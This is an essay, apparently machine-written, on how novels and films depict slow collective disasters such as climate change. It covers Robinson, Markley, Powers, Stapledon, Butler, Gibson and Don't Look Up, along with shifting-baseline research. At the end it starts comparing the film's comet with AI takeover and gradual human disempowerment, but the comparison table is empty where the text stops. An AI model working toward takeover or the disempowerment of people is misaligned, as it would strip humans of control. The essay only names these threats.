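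A novel built this way can leave open what caused its events. In *Technocracy and Empire*, Farrell (2021) quotes the novelist Francis Spufford, who valued fiction because it can present several possible causes of an event without deciding how much each one counted. By the end of Robinson's book, carbon dioxide is falling after strikes, sabotage, a new currency and a new religion, and Robinson never says which did the most. That uncertainty suits a subject with many small causes, but readers can't learn from the novel which remedy worked.

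### What a committee scene can show

In an early chapter of the novel, which Robinson published separately as *A Time of Troubles* (2020), the countries that signed the Paris Agreement hold an emergency meeting after a heatwave kills twenty million people in India. The leader of the Indian delegation accuses the others of ignoring everything they had promised, and nobody has the heart to say that India missed its targets too. Robinson explains that India burned coal because it needed electricity quickly and cheaply, and foreign investors wanted a good return. The woman presiding says that they obviously have to do better, and the delegates nod because they are too ashamed to applaud.

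Soon they are bargaining again, and emissions continue. Most of the future heatwaves will strike poor countries in or near the tropics, so the disaster comes to look like one regional problem among many.

None of the delegates wants anyone to die, and most could defend their position to voters at home, yet together they do almost nothing. This is hard to show in a story about a hero, whose failure usually comes from a stronger enemy or a fatal flaw. Robinson uses neither, and in a few pages he shows how a harm that nobody intends can continue even after everyone in the room has understood it.

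A committee can also change what each country gains by its choices in Gardiner's prisoner's dilemma, which a brave individual can't do. Mary Murphy, the Irish diplomat who heads the Ministry, persuades the central banks to create a "carbon coin", a digital currency that they pay to people who take carbon out of the air or leave it in the ground. Robinson took the idea from a paper by Delton Chen. If the coin is worth enough, a country with oil can profit by not selling it, so restraint no longer depends on generosity. The banks still have to cooperate, but there are far fewer of them than people burning fuel.

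Robinson gives these discussions the space that other novelists would give to action. The Lowy Institute's *Book review*, by Sam Roggeveen, points out that he describes the central bankers' debate in detail. When a suspected Russian drone kills one of Mary's colleagues, Robinson reports the death afterwards, in a matter-of-fact way.

Many readers find this hard going. Roggeveen thinks that people without training in economics will struggle to judge whether Robinson's new economic order would work. Phil Christman, reviewing the book for The New Atlantis, complains about a chapter that explains the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, and then lists several alternatives. He doesn't mind the information itself, but objects that Robinson hasn't worked it into the action or dialogue, and that the characters meanwhile have nothing to do. Robinson defends the changes of form as part of the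 fun. He had dramatised so many meetings in earlier books that he thought everyone would be relieved to get only the notes.

### Two central characters and one disaster

To hold the reader's attention, Robinson opens with an individual instead of a committee. Frank May is a young American aid worker in a small city in northern India. The wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, reaches 35 degrees Celsius. At that point sweat no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will die within hours. When the power fails, Frank runs an air conditioner off a generator and takes in as many people as he can, until robbers steal the equipment at gunpoint. Everyone heads for the lake, but the water is hotter than their bodies. By the end Frank seems to be the only person left alive.

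Wolfe (2020), in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews The Ministry for the Future*, suggests that the heatwave passage may be the most harrowing in all of Robinson's fiction. Christman admires the passage too, though he calls the book a failure as a novel. It has most of what a catastrophe that nobody intends lacks, including one place, a few terrible days and a man trying to stay alive. Australian Book Review argues that short fiction about the climate tends to hide the long process behind what Robinson has called "moments of dramatic breakdown". It argues that he avoids this by joining more than a hundred short pieces into a history of the future. Robinson also questions how much his disaster would change. Soon after the emergency meeting, the heatwave looks likely to be mourned by everybody and then forgotten, like mass shootings in the United States. At first it transforms politics only in India, where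 voters throw out the government.

Frank later breaks down, takes Mary hostage in her home and makes her admit that she isn't doing everything she can. *Of Course They Would* (Canavan, 2020) calls *The Ministry for the Future* a novel about bureaucracy, but also says that this meeting, about an eighth of the way through, jolts the scattered book into a new state. Robinson calls the scenes with Mary and Frank the "spine" of the novel and says that the dramatised scene is still the basic unit of fiction.

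Before the kidnapping, Frank works out that one person has an eight-billionth of humanity's power, and cheers himself up with the thought that some poisons work in parts per billion. The comparison overstates the power of his share, because his influence comes from getting into the home of an official who can telephone central bankers. Most people will never have such a chance, so his success is little evidence of what an average share of power can do.

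Several characters turn to violence. Clouds of small drones bring down sixty passenger jets on what becomes known as Crash Day. The Ministry itself has a secret "black wing", and Mary's chief of staff, Badim, is involved in it. Robinson explains in his reply to critics that he wrote Badim's part like a detective story with too few clues. Readers have to decide what Badim ordered, and so consider what they would have allowed.

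This use of a hidden plot is clever, but it brings back the kind of story that an institution was supposed to replace, in which a few determined people follow a plan. Nobody intends the warming in Robinson's novel, but some of the people who help stop it may be conspirators. Interviewers have kept asking him about this. In Hamner's *Odd Couples, Carbon Coins, and Narrative Scopes*, Robinson objected that using the noun "eco-terrorism" is itself a political act, and Lykkeberg (2025) raised the subject again in *To Capture the Present Moment*, five years after the novel came out.

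Shields finds another, less obvious plot in the carbon dioxide figures that Robinson mentions along the way. They climb to 475 parts per million and then drop to 451, which gives the novel a rising action, a climax and a falling action, much like a tragedy in which the characters escape their fate. Shields compares the figures with a 2012 projection by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They match closely at first, but then the OECD's curve levels off while Robinson's falls sharply. A long plateau would have made a poor ending, but it would have been easier to believe, since a drop of 24 parts per million means that the air loses about 190 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than four years of emissions at today's rate.

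### *The Deluge*

Stephen Markley's *The Deluge* (2023), a novel of nearly 900 pages, deals with many of the same subjects in the United States from 2013 to around 2040. Markley also mixes documents with ordinary chapters. A policy analyst called Ashir al-Hasan writes his chapters as official papers, but he keeps digressing into his private life. This partly solves the problem Christman found in Robinson's essays, because the account of a climate bill is also about the lonely man writing it. Through Ashir, Markley can show politicians and lobbyists weakening the bill one clause at a time, in a rough American counterpart to Robinson's meeting in Zurich.

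Markley uses far fewer voices than Robinson and works harder to make them distinct. He addresses Keeper, a drug addict in a declining Ohio town, as "you". Keeper has little interest in the climate, but he needs money and drifts into the plans of people who care about it. Through him, Markley shows how somebody can contribute to an enormous event without understanding it, whereas nearly all of Robinson's witnesses understand what they have seen.

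Markley depends on heroes and spectacle at least as much as Robinson does. His activists gather around Kate Morris, a leader so charming that other characters talk about her constantly, and a firestorm in Los Angeles provides the terror, as the Indian heatwave does for Robinson. The small cast makes the book easier to follow, but it also makes the fate of a country seem to depend on a few remarkable people who keep meeting one another.

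### Nine people and a forest

Richard Powers's *The Overstory* (2018) has nine main characters and no institution to connect them. It is more about the destruction of forests than the climate, but the two subjects present a similar difficulty. Trees grow so slowly that people hardly notice, and millions of customers share responsibility for cutting them down.

Powers begins with stories that could each stand alone. In the first, an Iowa farmer photographs the same chestnut tree from the same spot every month, and his descendants continue after his death. Anyone who flicks through the stack of photographs can watch three-quarters of a century of growth in a few seconds. Meanwhile, a blight kills almost every other American chestnut, and the family's marriages, quarrels and deaths take place outside the frame. The stack makes a very slow process visible in an object that a character can hold,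 but only because several generations each did a small, dull task without knowing what it was for.

Five of the nine main characters in Richard Powers's *The Overstory* eventually meet while trying to stop the logging of ancient trees in the American West. The other four never join them, though one, a botanist, writes a book that some of the five read. This structure lets Powers show how people who have nothing in common become a movement, and how one person's work reaches strangers. He also shows why groups fail to act. When a professor collapses during a lecture on why bystanders don't help, Adam, a psychology student, hesitates because he thinks it may be part of the lesson.

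Once the five activists in Richard Powers's *The Overstory* have met, they have a fairly conventional adventure. They set fire to logging equipment, one of them dies, and years later one betrays another to the police. Powers has five heroes instead of one, and he chooses people who notice the damage and resist it. The millions who buy the timber therefore remain in the background, although they are the reason for the logging.

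Critics disagree about what this achieves. According to Hopkinson, Marco Caracciolo praises *The Overstory* because its structure resembles a network of computer algorithms, which Powers uses to show that computers won't solve the crisis. Min Hyoung Song objects that plots which move steadily towards a resolution suggest that people are in control. He thinks the novel's ending tries to tie up the story while stressing how powerless people are. If Song is right, readers get the satisfaction of an ending without any idea of what the characters could have done better. His criticism is fair to the last part, where the activists are dead, scattered or in prison, but less fair to the beginning. The photographs of the chestnut resolve nothing, and they show slow change better than anything else in the book.

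### Can a good novel be written about "we"?

In his 2021 review, Christman asks whether anyone can write a good novel about "we", meaning humanity as a whole, and concludes that such a "we" is too abstract to have a personality. He quotes Mary's last thoughts, in which she assures everyone she has known that "we will keep going", and replies that novels are for the living. He also complains that Robinson's dozens of eyewitnesses all sound the same. He has doubts even about the depiction of the heatwave, because anybody would feel Frank's terror and thirst, so the reader learns very little about Frank.

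The philosopher David Storey replied in a letter to The New Atlantis that Frank's lack of individuality is the point. He compared Christman with Updike, whose demand for an individual moral adventure Ghosh had already attacked. Storey argued that climate change has no "smoking gun", and that the best substitute he knows of is a heatwave that would hurt any reader in the same way. He had decided to assign the opening chapters to his students in a course on climate ethics.

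Christman replied that he had never asked for heroes who are an even match for the world. "Circumstances are big; I am small," he wrote. He thinks fiction often deals best with the collective through an individual. His example is Joanna Russ, a science fiction writer whose heroines know that the sexism they face is much larger than they are. Sometimes they have only bad choices and must live with the guilt of making one. Years later he still uses her novels to make sense of the world, but a few months after reviewing Robinson he could hardly remember whole sections of the book.

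Storey's choice of chapters supports Christman's case more than his own. The part Storey wanted to teach has one central character, one town and one disaster, so we can learn little from its power about whether a novelist can do without them. Still, Christman treats two separate objections as one. A writer with a better ear could fix the first, that Robinson's witnesses sound alike, but no writer could fix the second, that "we" can never be interesting.

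The second complaint fits Mary's closing thoughts better than the rest of the book. According to Shields, about thirty chapters use "we", but it means a different group each time, usually in a particular place. In one, Robinson has an unnamed carer recall how "we" flew Frank to Glasgow after the heatwave, kept him cool and took him for walks at night. This "we" is a concrete group of people looking after a patient who hardly speaks.

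The critics who admire the many voices in Robinson's novel and the critic who hears only one may both be right. *The Political Form of Postmodernism* (2023) reads the book through Mikhail Bakhtin, the Russian theorist of novels in which many voices compete. Robinson certainly includes many points of view, since a refugee and a banker see and want different things. He is much worse at making them speak differently, and readers probably remember how a character speaks more easily than the character's position in the world economy.

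Robinson's reply to another critic, Jessica Green, suggests that readers easily forget these chapters. Green had asked in an article whether the world's bankers could save the climate. Robinson answered no, said that this was not the story he had told, and listed thirteen chapters about mass action, including a month-long popular takeover in the style of the Paris Commune and student debt strikes in America. He recommended the critic Alex Woloch on novels of "low protagonicity", which use many minor characters to portray events too large for a hero. But readers are likely to remember the two people who recur throughout the book better than a crowd that appears in only one chapter.

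### Two billion years

A writer can also replace the hero by lengthening the story until no single life matters much. Christman describes several ways Robinson has tried to cover centuries while keeping the same characters. The colonists in his Mars trilogy take a treatment that lets them live to extreme old age, and the heroes of *The Years of Rice and Salt* are repeatedly reincarnated.

The philosopher Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over two billion years, from his own time to the end of life on Neptune. People of our kind, the First Men, build a world state that runs on Antarctic coal and collapses when the coal runs out. Stapledon covers this in a few pages. He starts with recognisable politicians and quarrels, but according to Standard Ebooks' *Last and First Men*, he increasingly turns from individuals to overviews of vast periods. Charts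 show the reader where the story has got to, and each covers a much longer span than the one before.

At this speed, a process too slow for anyone to notice becomes an event. Seas rise, species split and a way of life disappears within a sentence. Stapledon can also make humanity the main character, although Chakrabarty thinks nobody can experience being a species. Stapledon gets around this by changing the humans. *Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon* (Heller, 2022) describes how the eighteenth human species seeks a full consciousness of itself as a single race. Its members can join their minds by telepathy, so they can experience being a species. The invention makes Chakrabarty's problem clearer but doesn't solve it for real people, who can't join their minds this way.

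Heller says that the book has never been widely popular because it lacks traditional characters and adventure, though science fiction writers respect it. Its enormous scale also makes the end of our civilisation seem less important. Human civilisation falls so many times that it is hard to feel more than curiosity about our own collapse. Another seventeen species follow ours, which gives a reader little encouragement to burn less coal.

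Stapledon partly makes up for this with his narrator. One of the Last Men is dictating *Last and First Men* into the mind of an English author, who believes he is making it up. The narrator tells readers in the opening lines, "We can help you, and we need your help." The Last Men are dying too, because a disorder spreading among the stars has reached the sun. They know how the human story ends, and this gives the narrator's account an urgency that two billion years of history would otherwise lack.

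### A historian in 2393

A narrator who looks back can say things that nobody could have known at the time. The philosopher Arthur Danto gave the example "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618," which nobody could have said in 1618 because nobody knew how long the war would last. Much of what people want from a story about climate change can also be known only in hindsight, including when the disaster began, which decisions mattered and how it ended.

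*The Collapse of Western Civilization* (2014), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is told by a future historian. In 2393, a scholar in the Second People's Republic of China looks back three hundred years to the Great Collapse of 2093, when the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated and set off a mass migration. Oreskes told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that they wanted to turn a mass of scientific predictions into something people could easily understand, and chose a future historian to make the story engaging.

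Because the historian gives the collapse a date, readers see ordinary years of their own lifetimes as the years before it, and a failed climate conference as a step towards it. The historian blames Western leaders' excessive faith in free markets, which the fossil fuel industry and its allies reinforced, and scientists' refusal to treat a danger as real until they were 95 per cent sure of it. The historian presents this rule as a curious custom of the period, but to a reader in 2014 it was good practice. Most novelists would have trouble making it look strange through the eyes of a character who accepted it.

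The historian is most astonished that "the victims knew what was happening and why", as Daily Kos' *How Climate Change Destroyed Our Civilization* quotes from the original essay. Oreskes and Conway (2014), in *The Collapse of Western Civilization*, add that later scholars still argue over why scientists, whose job was to understand the threat, failed to appreciate how large it was. The distance of three centuries lets the historian sound merely puzzled when asking a question that would make a contemporary sound like an angry campaigner.

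The obvious drawback of this method is that none of the dead is a character. The historian reports droughts, riots and vast numbers of deaths in the tone of a textbook, which would be hard to sustain in a book much longer than this one's hundred or so pages. Robinson's heatwave also kills twenty million people, but his readers experience it through Frank, who is in the lake.

Hindsight in a novel is also invented. NCSE's *End Times*, a review from an American group that defends science teaching, asks whether it is possible to write a history of the future. A real historian of the Thirty Years' War has archives that can prove a theory wrong, while Oreskes and Conway's fictional historian has only what they provide. Resilience's *The Collapse of Western Civilization* points out that the book returns to the subject of their earlier *Merchants of Doubt*, which described how a few scientists and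 their corporate backers spread doubt about research on tobacco and the climate. Oreskes and Conway may well be right about the causes, but their scholar of 2393 can't confirm it, because he or she is repeating what they already believed.

In the first version, an essay, Oreskes and Conway (2013) dated Western culture from 1540 to 2073. In the version published a year later, they moved the collapse to 2093. The argument doesn't depend on the exact year, but a precise date makes the outcome feel settled, and readers who think a disaster is certain may see little point in trying to prevent it.

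Robinson's eyewitnesses are a compromise between Frank in the lake and the scholar in China. They lived through the events and speak late enough to know what their experience meant, but not centuries after everyone they knew has died. Robinson can use them because his story turns out fairly well within about thirty years.

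## How can fiction show a decline that its characters have got used to?

Oreskes and Conway's historian finds our century astonishing because he or she never lived in it. Most characters in climate fiction live through the change, and people who live through a slow change tend to stop noticing it. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described one form of this in a one-page 1995 paper, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries".

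### Eight generations of cod

A shifting baseline is the tendency to take recent conditions as normal, so that a long decline goes unnoticed. Pauly, a fisheries scientist, argued that people in his profession judge change against the fish stocks they knew at the start of their careers. By the time the next generation starts work there are fewer fish, and its members take that smaller stock as their baseline.

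Suppose a sea holds 100,000 tonnes of cod, and a quarter of the remaining stock disappears during each generation's working life. After eight generations, about 10,000 tonnes are left (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10).

| Generation | Tonnes at the start of its career | Tonnes at the end | Loss it has seen | Loss since the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 75,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 75,000 | 56,300 | 25% | 44% |
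| 4 | 42,200 | 31,600 | 25% | 68% |
| 8 | 13,300 | 10,000 | 25% | 90% |

If each of eight generations loses a quarter of the fish it started with, the stock falls by 90 per cent, though nobody has seen a loss of more than a quarter. If the eighth generation then repairs all the damage it remembers, the stock will return to only 13 per cent of its original size.

Pauly wanted scientists to take old stories more seriously. A colleague's grandfather, who fished between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s, used to complain about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets. Pauly considered this as factual as a temperature record, though scientists had no obvious way to include it in their models. In a later talk, *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries* (Pauly, 2016), he showed photographs of anglers at Key West, Florida, with their trophy fish in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. He captioned the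 1980s picture "They are still happy and proud". As with the chestnut photographs in *The Overstory*, only someone who compares the pictures can see what has been lost.

Surveys mostly support Pauly. Among 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California, the old ones named five times as many depleted species as the young ones. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared older and younger people's views of their environment. The studies contained 77 measures, of which 64 pointed clearly one way or the other. In 55 of those 64, older people had the higher baseline. The pattern was strongest for natural resources such as fish (22 of 23 measures) and weaker for climate change (24 of 31).

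This kind of count gives small and large differences the same weight, and none of the studies followed the same people through their lives. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was. Soga and Gaston doubt that false memories explain much, because the environment had got worse in nearly all the places studied.

### When hot weather stops being news

Pauly's baseline moves as one generation replaces another, but people's idea of normal weather seems to shift much faster. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used 2.18 billion tweets sent in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of tweets containing weather words with how far the temperature was from that county's average for the same week in 1981–1990.

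People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but this effect wore off. In the coldest part of the data, a week three degrees Celsius below the old average drew extra comment when such cold was new, but no extra comment once a county had experienced it for more than five years in a row. Remarks about unusual heat seemed to fade even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. The researchers concluded that people were comparing the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, mostly in the more recent part of that period.

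People may have stopped mentioning the heat because they had bought air conditioners and no longer minded it. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather still made people unhappy after they had stopped remarking on it.

The team then applied this moving baseline to forty simulations of the American climate up to 2100 that assumed very high emissions. The warming is enormous compared with 1981–2010, but the average year is only slightly warmer than what people would by then consider normal, and about one year in four feels cooler than expected.

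This doesn't mean people will get used to everything. Tweets show what people choose to say in public, which isn't the same as what they remember. The study also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think floods, fires and storms may be harder to treat as normal.

### Skating on the lake

Lake Carnegie, in Princeton, New Jersey, froze almost every winter in the late 1960s. By 2021, the chance of a freeze in any given winter had dropped to about one in five (Princeton University, 2021). If winters are independent of one another, a student who spends four winters there has a 41 per cent chance of never seeing the lake freeze (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

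Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at the university, read old local newspapers and talked to long-term residents, and found that people felt the loss of skating keenly. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the research team's account of its work, says this finding led to the idea that a yes-or-no record might reach people who ignore a temperature curve. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

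SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* describes the main experiment, in which 766 Americans read about an invented town, Townsville, with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. Half of them saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the data so that both trends were equally strong. People who saw the temperatures rated the effect of climate change on the town at an average of 6.6 on a scale of 1 to 10, and people who saw the lake record rated it at 7.5. A second experiment, with 235 people and records from five real lakes, had a similar result, 6.7 against 7.8. The paper reports a moderate effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54).

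A further experiment, with 392 people, suggests why. Of those who saw the lake record, 73 per cent thought the pattern changed at some point, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw the temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely about when it changed. The researchers call this an "illusion" of sudden change, because the underlying trend was gradual in both graphs. They accept that other things may have contributed, such as people's feelings about skating and a yes-or-no graph being easier to read.

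Many novelists use the same technique. Carson's silent spring is a yes-or-no record, because the birds either sing or they don't. But the technique has a drawback for anyone depicting a gradual catastrophe, since readers notice the loss partly because it seems more sudden than it was.

### The narrator's problem

A novelist who tells a story through one character is limited to that character's sense of what is normal. A woman who has lived through fifteen hot Aprils has no reason to mention the sixteenth, so she can't tell the reader that April used to be cool. If she keeps mentioning the change anyway, she no longer sounds like someone who lives there.

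Science fiction writers face a version of this problem in every book, because their characters take for granted a world the reader has never seen. In Gizmodo's interview *William Gibson On the Apocalypse, America, and The Peripheral's Ending*, the novelist makes fun of the "well, Bob, you know" paragraph, in which one character tells another what both already know. Gibson prefers to leave out such explanations and let readers work out the world from how people behave.

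A narrator who treats a decline as normal can still reveal it, because the reader comes to the book with an older baseline than the characters have. Worlds Without End reprints the opening chapters of Octavia Butler's *Parable of the Sower* (1993), the diary of Lauren Olamina, a teenager in a walled neighbourhood near Los Angeles, which begins in July 2024. Lauren writes that a day was hot "as usual" and that people must have been crazy to live without a wall. When she cycles across town to be baptised, she passes a headless corpse and catches herself looking around for the head. Butler doesn't have to explain that things have got worse, because readers in 1993 could compare Lauren's street with their own and be shocked by what she accepts as normal.

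Butler also gives Lauren a condition that keeps her from getting used to some things. Because of a drug her mother took, Lauren feels the pain of anyone she sees suffering. She thinks it normal to go out only in an armed group, but the sight of each injured stranger on the way to church still hurts her. Her condition exaggerates what Moore and colleagues found in the tweets, where people kept suffering from conditions they no longer thought worth mentioning.

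The method depends on when the reader lives. The years Butler imagined have now arrived, and a reader who grew up with gated communities and wildfire smoke will find the early pages less surprising than Butler's first readers did.

### An old person's memory

Butler's other solution is to put people with different baselines in the same house. Lauren remembers taking in the washing with her stepmother one night when she was seven. Her stepmother says that as a child she could hardly see the stars because of the city lights. Lauren points out that there are city lights now. Her stepmother replies that there are nowhere near as many as there were, and that children today have no idea. Lauren says she would rather have the stars.

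In this short scene, the girl sees a beautiful sky, while her stepmother sees a sign that the country can no longer afford electricity, and both are right. Butler also avoids making characters tell each other things they already know, since an adult has a natural reason to tell a child about the past.

Old people's memories are less useful as a warning because the young have heard them so often. Lauren's elders talk whenever they can about the good old days and how they will return. The adults see the ride to a real church as a trip back to those days, while most of the children just enjoy getting outside the wall. Lauren notes drily that the adults keep saying things will get better, but they never have. Her elders remember the higher baseline accurately, but because of that memory they wait for a recovery instead of preparing for what is coming.

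The title of George Turner's *The Sea and Summer* (1987) comes from Alison Conway's memory of loving both as a child. She is a mother in Melbourne in the 2040s, and by the time her sons are growing up, the heat hardly lets up and the sea is coming into the city. The two words still mean the same things, but she can't feel the same way about them, and her sons never did.

### Surviving objects

A writer can also show the decline through objects left over from before it. At the church where Lauren is baptised, the lavatories still have their signs for men and women. There are also notices about not putting paper in the toilets and using a bucket of water for washing. Lauren copies these into her diary without comment, and the reader can infer that the plumbing has failed. The water for the baptism costs so much that several families have to share the expense.

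Gibson described a real object of this kind in *How William Gibson created a post-climate apocalypse London* (Vincent, 2020). When he was a boy, his mother showed him a letter opener that a salesman had given her, and told him to be careful with it because it was made of a new material called plastic. Gibson can therefore just about remember a world with almost no plastic in it. He supposes the letter opener is still in a landfill somewhere, whole or in pieces.

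An object from the past avoids the exaggeration in grandparents' stories, but somebody has to know what it was for. Gibson's mother made the letter opener memorable by treating it as a wonder, whereas a boy who found it in a drawer today would just think it looked cheap.

### Two time-frames and a visitor from before

Turner set the main story of *The Sea and Summer* inside another one. Many centuries later, when the sea covers much of Melbourne, a scholar takes a visiting playwright to see the city's drowned tower blocks. The scholar has written a novel about the people who lived there, and that novel makes up most of the book. Readers therefore know from the start what will happen to the towers, while their residents are occupied with jobs, food and gangs.

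In the main story, Turner speeds up a slow change by moving his characters. Australians have divided into the Sweet, who have work, and the Swill, who live on state handouts in the towers. Alison Conway's husband loses his job and kills himself, and she and her sons have to move to the edge of the Swill's district. Its residents have had years to get used to poverty and flooding, but the Conways notice both because they arrive with the expectations of comfortable people.

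Gibson built the whole plot of *The Peripheral* (2014) around this sort of arrival. Flynne Fisher lives in a poor American town in the near future, where most of the money comes from making illegal drugs. While doing what she thinks is a job testing a computer game, she sees a woman murdered. The murder is real and takes place in London about seventy years later. People there can exchange information with the past, though any contact starts the past on a new course. Nobody can travel physically, so Flynne visits London by operating a peripheral, a realistic artificial body, from her own time.

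Londoners call what happened between the two periods the Jackpot. *The Ironic Transhumanity of William Gibson's The Peripheral* (Suoranta, 2016) describes it as a slow series of catastrophes that killed 80 per cent of humanity. Gibson told Gizmodo that it took about 40 years. He has Wilf Netherton, an alcoholic publicist, explain it. FoAM's reading notes, *The Peripheral* (2014), copy out passages in which Netherton tells Flynne that it was "no one thing" and had no particular beginning or end. Droughts, failed harvests, dying bees, useless antibiotics and several medium-sized epidemics all combined with the changing climate. Meanwhile, scientists made one marvellous discovery after another, which saved those who were left.

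Flynne's visit gives Gibson a way to explain the Jackpot. A Londoner would never ask another Londoner what it was, but Flynne has to ask, and Netherton has to answer, though he does so reluctantly. Gibson told Gizmodo that Netherton seemed to feel some embarrassment about it, which Gibson accepted but could never define exactly.

But a visitor doesn't stay surprised for long. "It's weird, then it's the way it is, then it's weird again," Gibson writes in a chapter called "Timesick". He also shows that a long memory may be no protection. Ainsley Lowbeer, an extremely old police officer who lived through Flynne's time, says it was a vile period, which people tend to forget because what came afterwards was so much worse. In Pauly's fisheries, the young set their baseline too low because they never saw the past, whereas Lowbeer saw a past that the Jackpot has since made look better than it was.

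Gibson gives the Jackpot no culprit, and Netherton puts it down to how people were and how many of them there were. Some critics find this too innocent. Henry Farrell, in his Programmable Mutter piece *The Peripheral*, points out that the rich and well connected mostly survived, and that a few criminal dynasties now run the world. He reads the name as a joke about a rigged game. Suoranta goes further and argues that the unequal distribution of wealth helped cause the deaths. The novel gives more support to Farrell's point about who survived than to Suoranta's claim about why the others died. Many people profited from the Jackpot, but nobody in the book seems to have planned it.

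### Getting used to it as it happens

Jenny Offill's *Weather* (2020) is set in Brooklyn around the 2016 election, with no ruined future and no visitor. Lizzie, a librarian, takes a second job answering letters to a podcast about climate change. The letters come from environmentalists and from people expecting the biblical end times. She reads that New York's temperatures will become life-altering by about 2047 and collects survival tips, but she keeps taking her son to school and worrying about her brother, a recovering addict.

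Offill writes in short fragments, so a frightening forecast may come just before a joke or a remark about a neighbour. Lizzie is alarmed each time, and then the next fragment is about something else. She still has the baseline that later characters will have lost, but Offill shows how little it helps her in daily life. This is probably the most accurate account of habituation in the four novels. It also includes the least physical decline, because hardly anything has happened yet to the place where Lizzie lives.

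### The decline, or only its two ends?

*The Peripheral* mainly shows a before and an after. The deaths of billions take up part of one conversation, and Gizmodo noted in a review that the consequences of the Jackpot "hover just out of view". Putting the two periods next to each other has an effect like the graph of the frozen lake. The reader sees bees in the first period and none in the second, which looks like a sudden drop, while characters living in between would have seen each year get slightly worse.

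But Flynne has been living in the early Jackpot all along, even though her chapters first appear to be set before it. She took it for a bad local economy. When Netherton lists honeybees among the things that vanished, she reflects that they have almost gone already. Gibson told Vincent that people tend to miss that if something like the Jackpot is happening, it has been happening for a long time.

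Butler shows three years of decline from inside a walled neighbourhood. Thieves come over the wall more and more often, Lauren's brother Keith is murdered, and her father disappears. The remaining residents adjust each time. Then attackers burn the neighbourhood down, and the diary becomes a story of survival on the road. The much longer decline, from the bright cities of the stepmother's childhood to the walls of 2024, appears only in the adults' memories.

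Turner comes closest to showing the middle of the decline. He follows the Conways for about two decades through several narrators, so the reader can watch the boys come to accept things that horrified their mother. He can do this at a tolerable length because the family falls in class much faster than the sea rises.

No novelist discussed here has written the worst decades at the pace people would live them. In The Quietus' *Missing The Jackpot* (2020), Gibson said that no culture has ever had a myth of a long apocalypse with many causes, and that nobody stands on a street corner with a sign saying the world will end in 200 years or so. The same year, he told Vincent that he planned a third book to fill in the century between his two periods, and that he wasn't looking forward to writing the worst part.

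## What is gained and lost when a slow disaster is told as a comet?

Butler, Turner and Gibson looked for ways to show a decline that takes decades. In *Don't Look Up* (2021), the director Adam McKay replaced it with a quick disaster. Two astronomers, Kate Dibiasky and Randall Mindy, discover a comet that will hit the Earth in about six months and kill everyone. They have the calculations, and there is a workable plan to push the comet off course, but they can't get anyone in power to take them seriously for long, and the comet hits. In the week of 27 December 2021, people watched more than 152 million hours of the film, then a weekly record for Netflix.

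### Who stands for what

The comet stands for climate change, which the characters never discuss. President Janie Orlean stands for politicians who can't see past the next election. She puts off the astronomers, uses the comet when it suits her, and eventually tells her supporters not to look at the sky. The hosts of a morning television show stand for news media that turn everything into entertainment. They tell Kate that they "keep the bad news light", and her warning gets less attention than a celebrity romance. Peter Isherwell, a technology billionaire who gives the president money, stands for corporate greed and the belief that technology will solve everything. When he learns that the comet contains valuable minerals, the president calls off the mission to deflect it so that his company can break it up and mine it, using untested machines that fail.

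McKay had wanted to make a climate film for years. In *"Don't Look Up" director Adam McKay on the challenges of making movies*, he told Roberts (2022) about some of his other ideas, including an epic without dialogue about two teenagers crossing a ruined America three or four centuries from now, and a war against countries and companies that refuse to stop burning carbon. He worried that audiences would see the epic as one more dystopia unconnected to their own world. Then the journalist David Sirota joked that the climate crisis was like a film in which an asteroid is approaching and nobody cares. McKay liked how simple this was, and calls the comet a "Clark Kent-level disguise for climate".

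McKay's production company, Hyperobject Industries, takes its name from Morton's word. McKay told High Country News that he had found the word in *The Uninhabitable Earth*, David Wallace-Wells's book on global warming. He began writing to Morton, who suggested he make a comedy.

Disguising climate change as a comet has advantages. It let McKay skip the complicated science and get straight to the jokes. George Marshall, founder of the British group Climate Outreach, says in DW's *'Don't Look Up'* (2022) that people can deal with climate change better when nobody has triggered their existing opinions about it.

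### What a comet leaves out

People did not cause McKay's comet, and as Physics World's reviewer points out, it is not a by-product of making money. Viewers can therefore fear it without thinking about their own cars' emissions. According to an essay from ECPS, a European centre that studies populism, dread about the whole planet is easier to narrate and digest when humans haven't caused the crisis.

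Ben Goldfarb, who interviewed McKay for High Country News, noticed two other differences between the comet and climate change. A comet either hits or misses, but warming varies by degree, and a planet that warms by two degrees is very different from one that warms by four. The comet also kills the people who argue about it, while those whom climate change will hurt most are not born yet. *Don't Look Up is a wonderful talking point* (Corser, 2022) adds that climate change harms some people far more than others, and that the global south, which will suffer the worst effects, hardly appears in the film.

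McKay's choice also removes Gardiner's dilemma, one of the main reasons sensible governments fail to act on climate change. A country that can deflect a comet should do it even if nobody helps, because otherwise the comet will destroy that country too. Its living citizens would both pay for the mission and be saved by it. Because one competent government is enough, McKay has to explain the failure by making the president selfish and the billionaire greedy. A viewer could easily conclude that honest politicians would soon solve climate change, but they would still need other countries to cooperate.

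The comet can also be compared with two ways people might lose control to AI: a deliberate takeover by AI systems and gradual disempowerment.

| | Comet in the film | Climate change | AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
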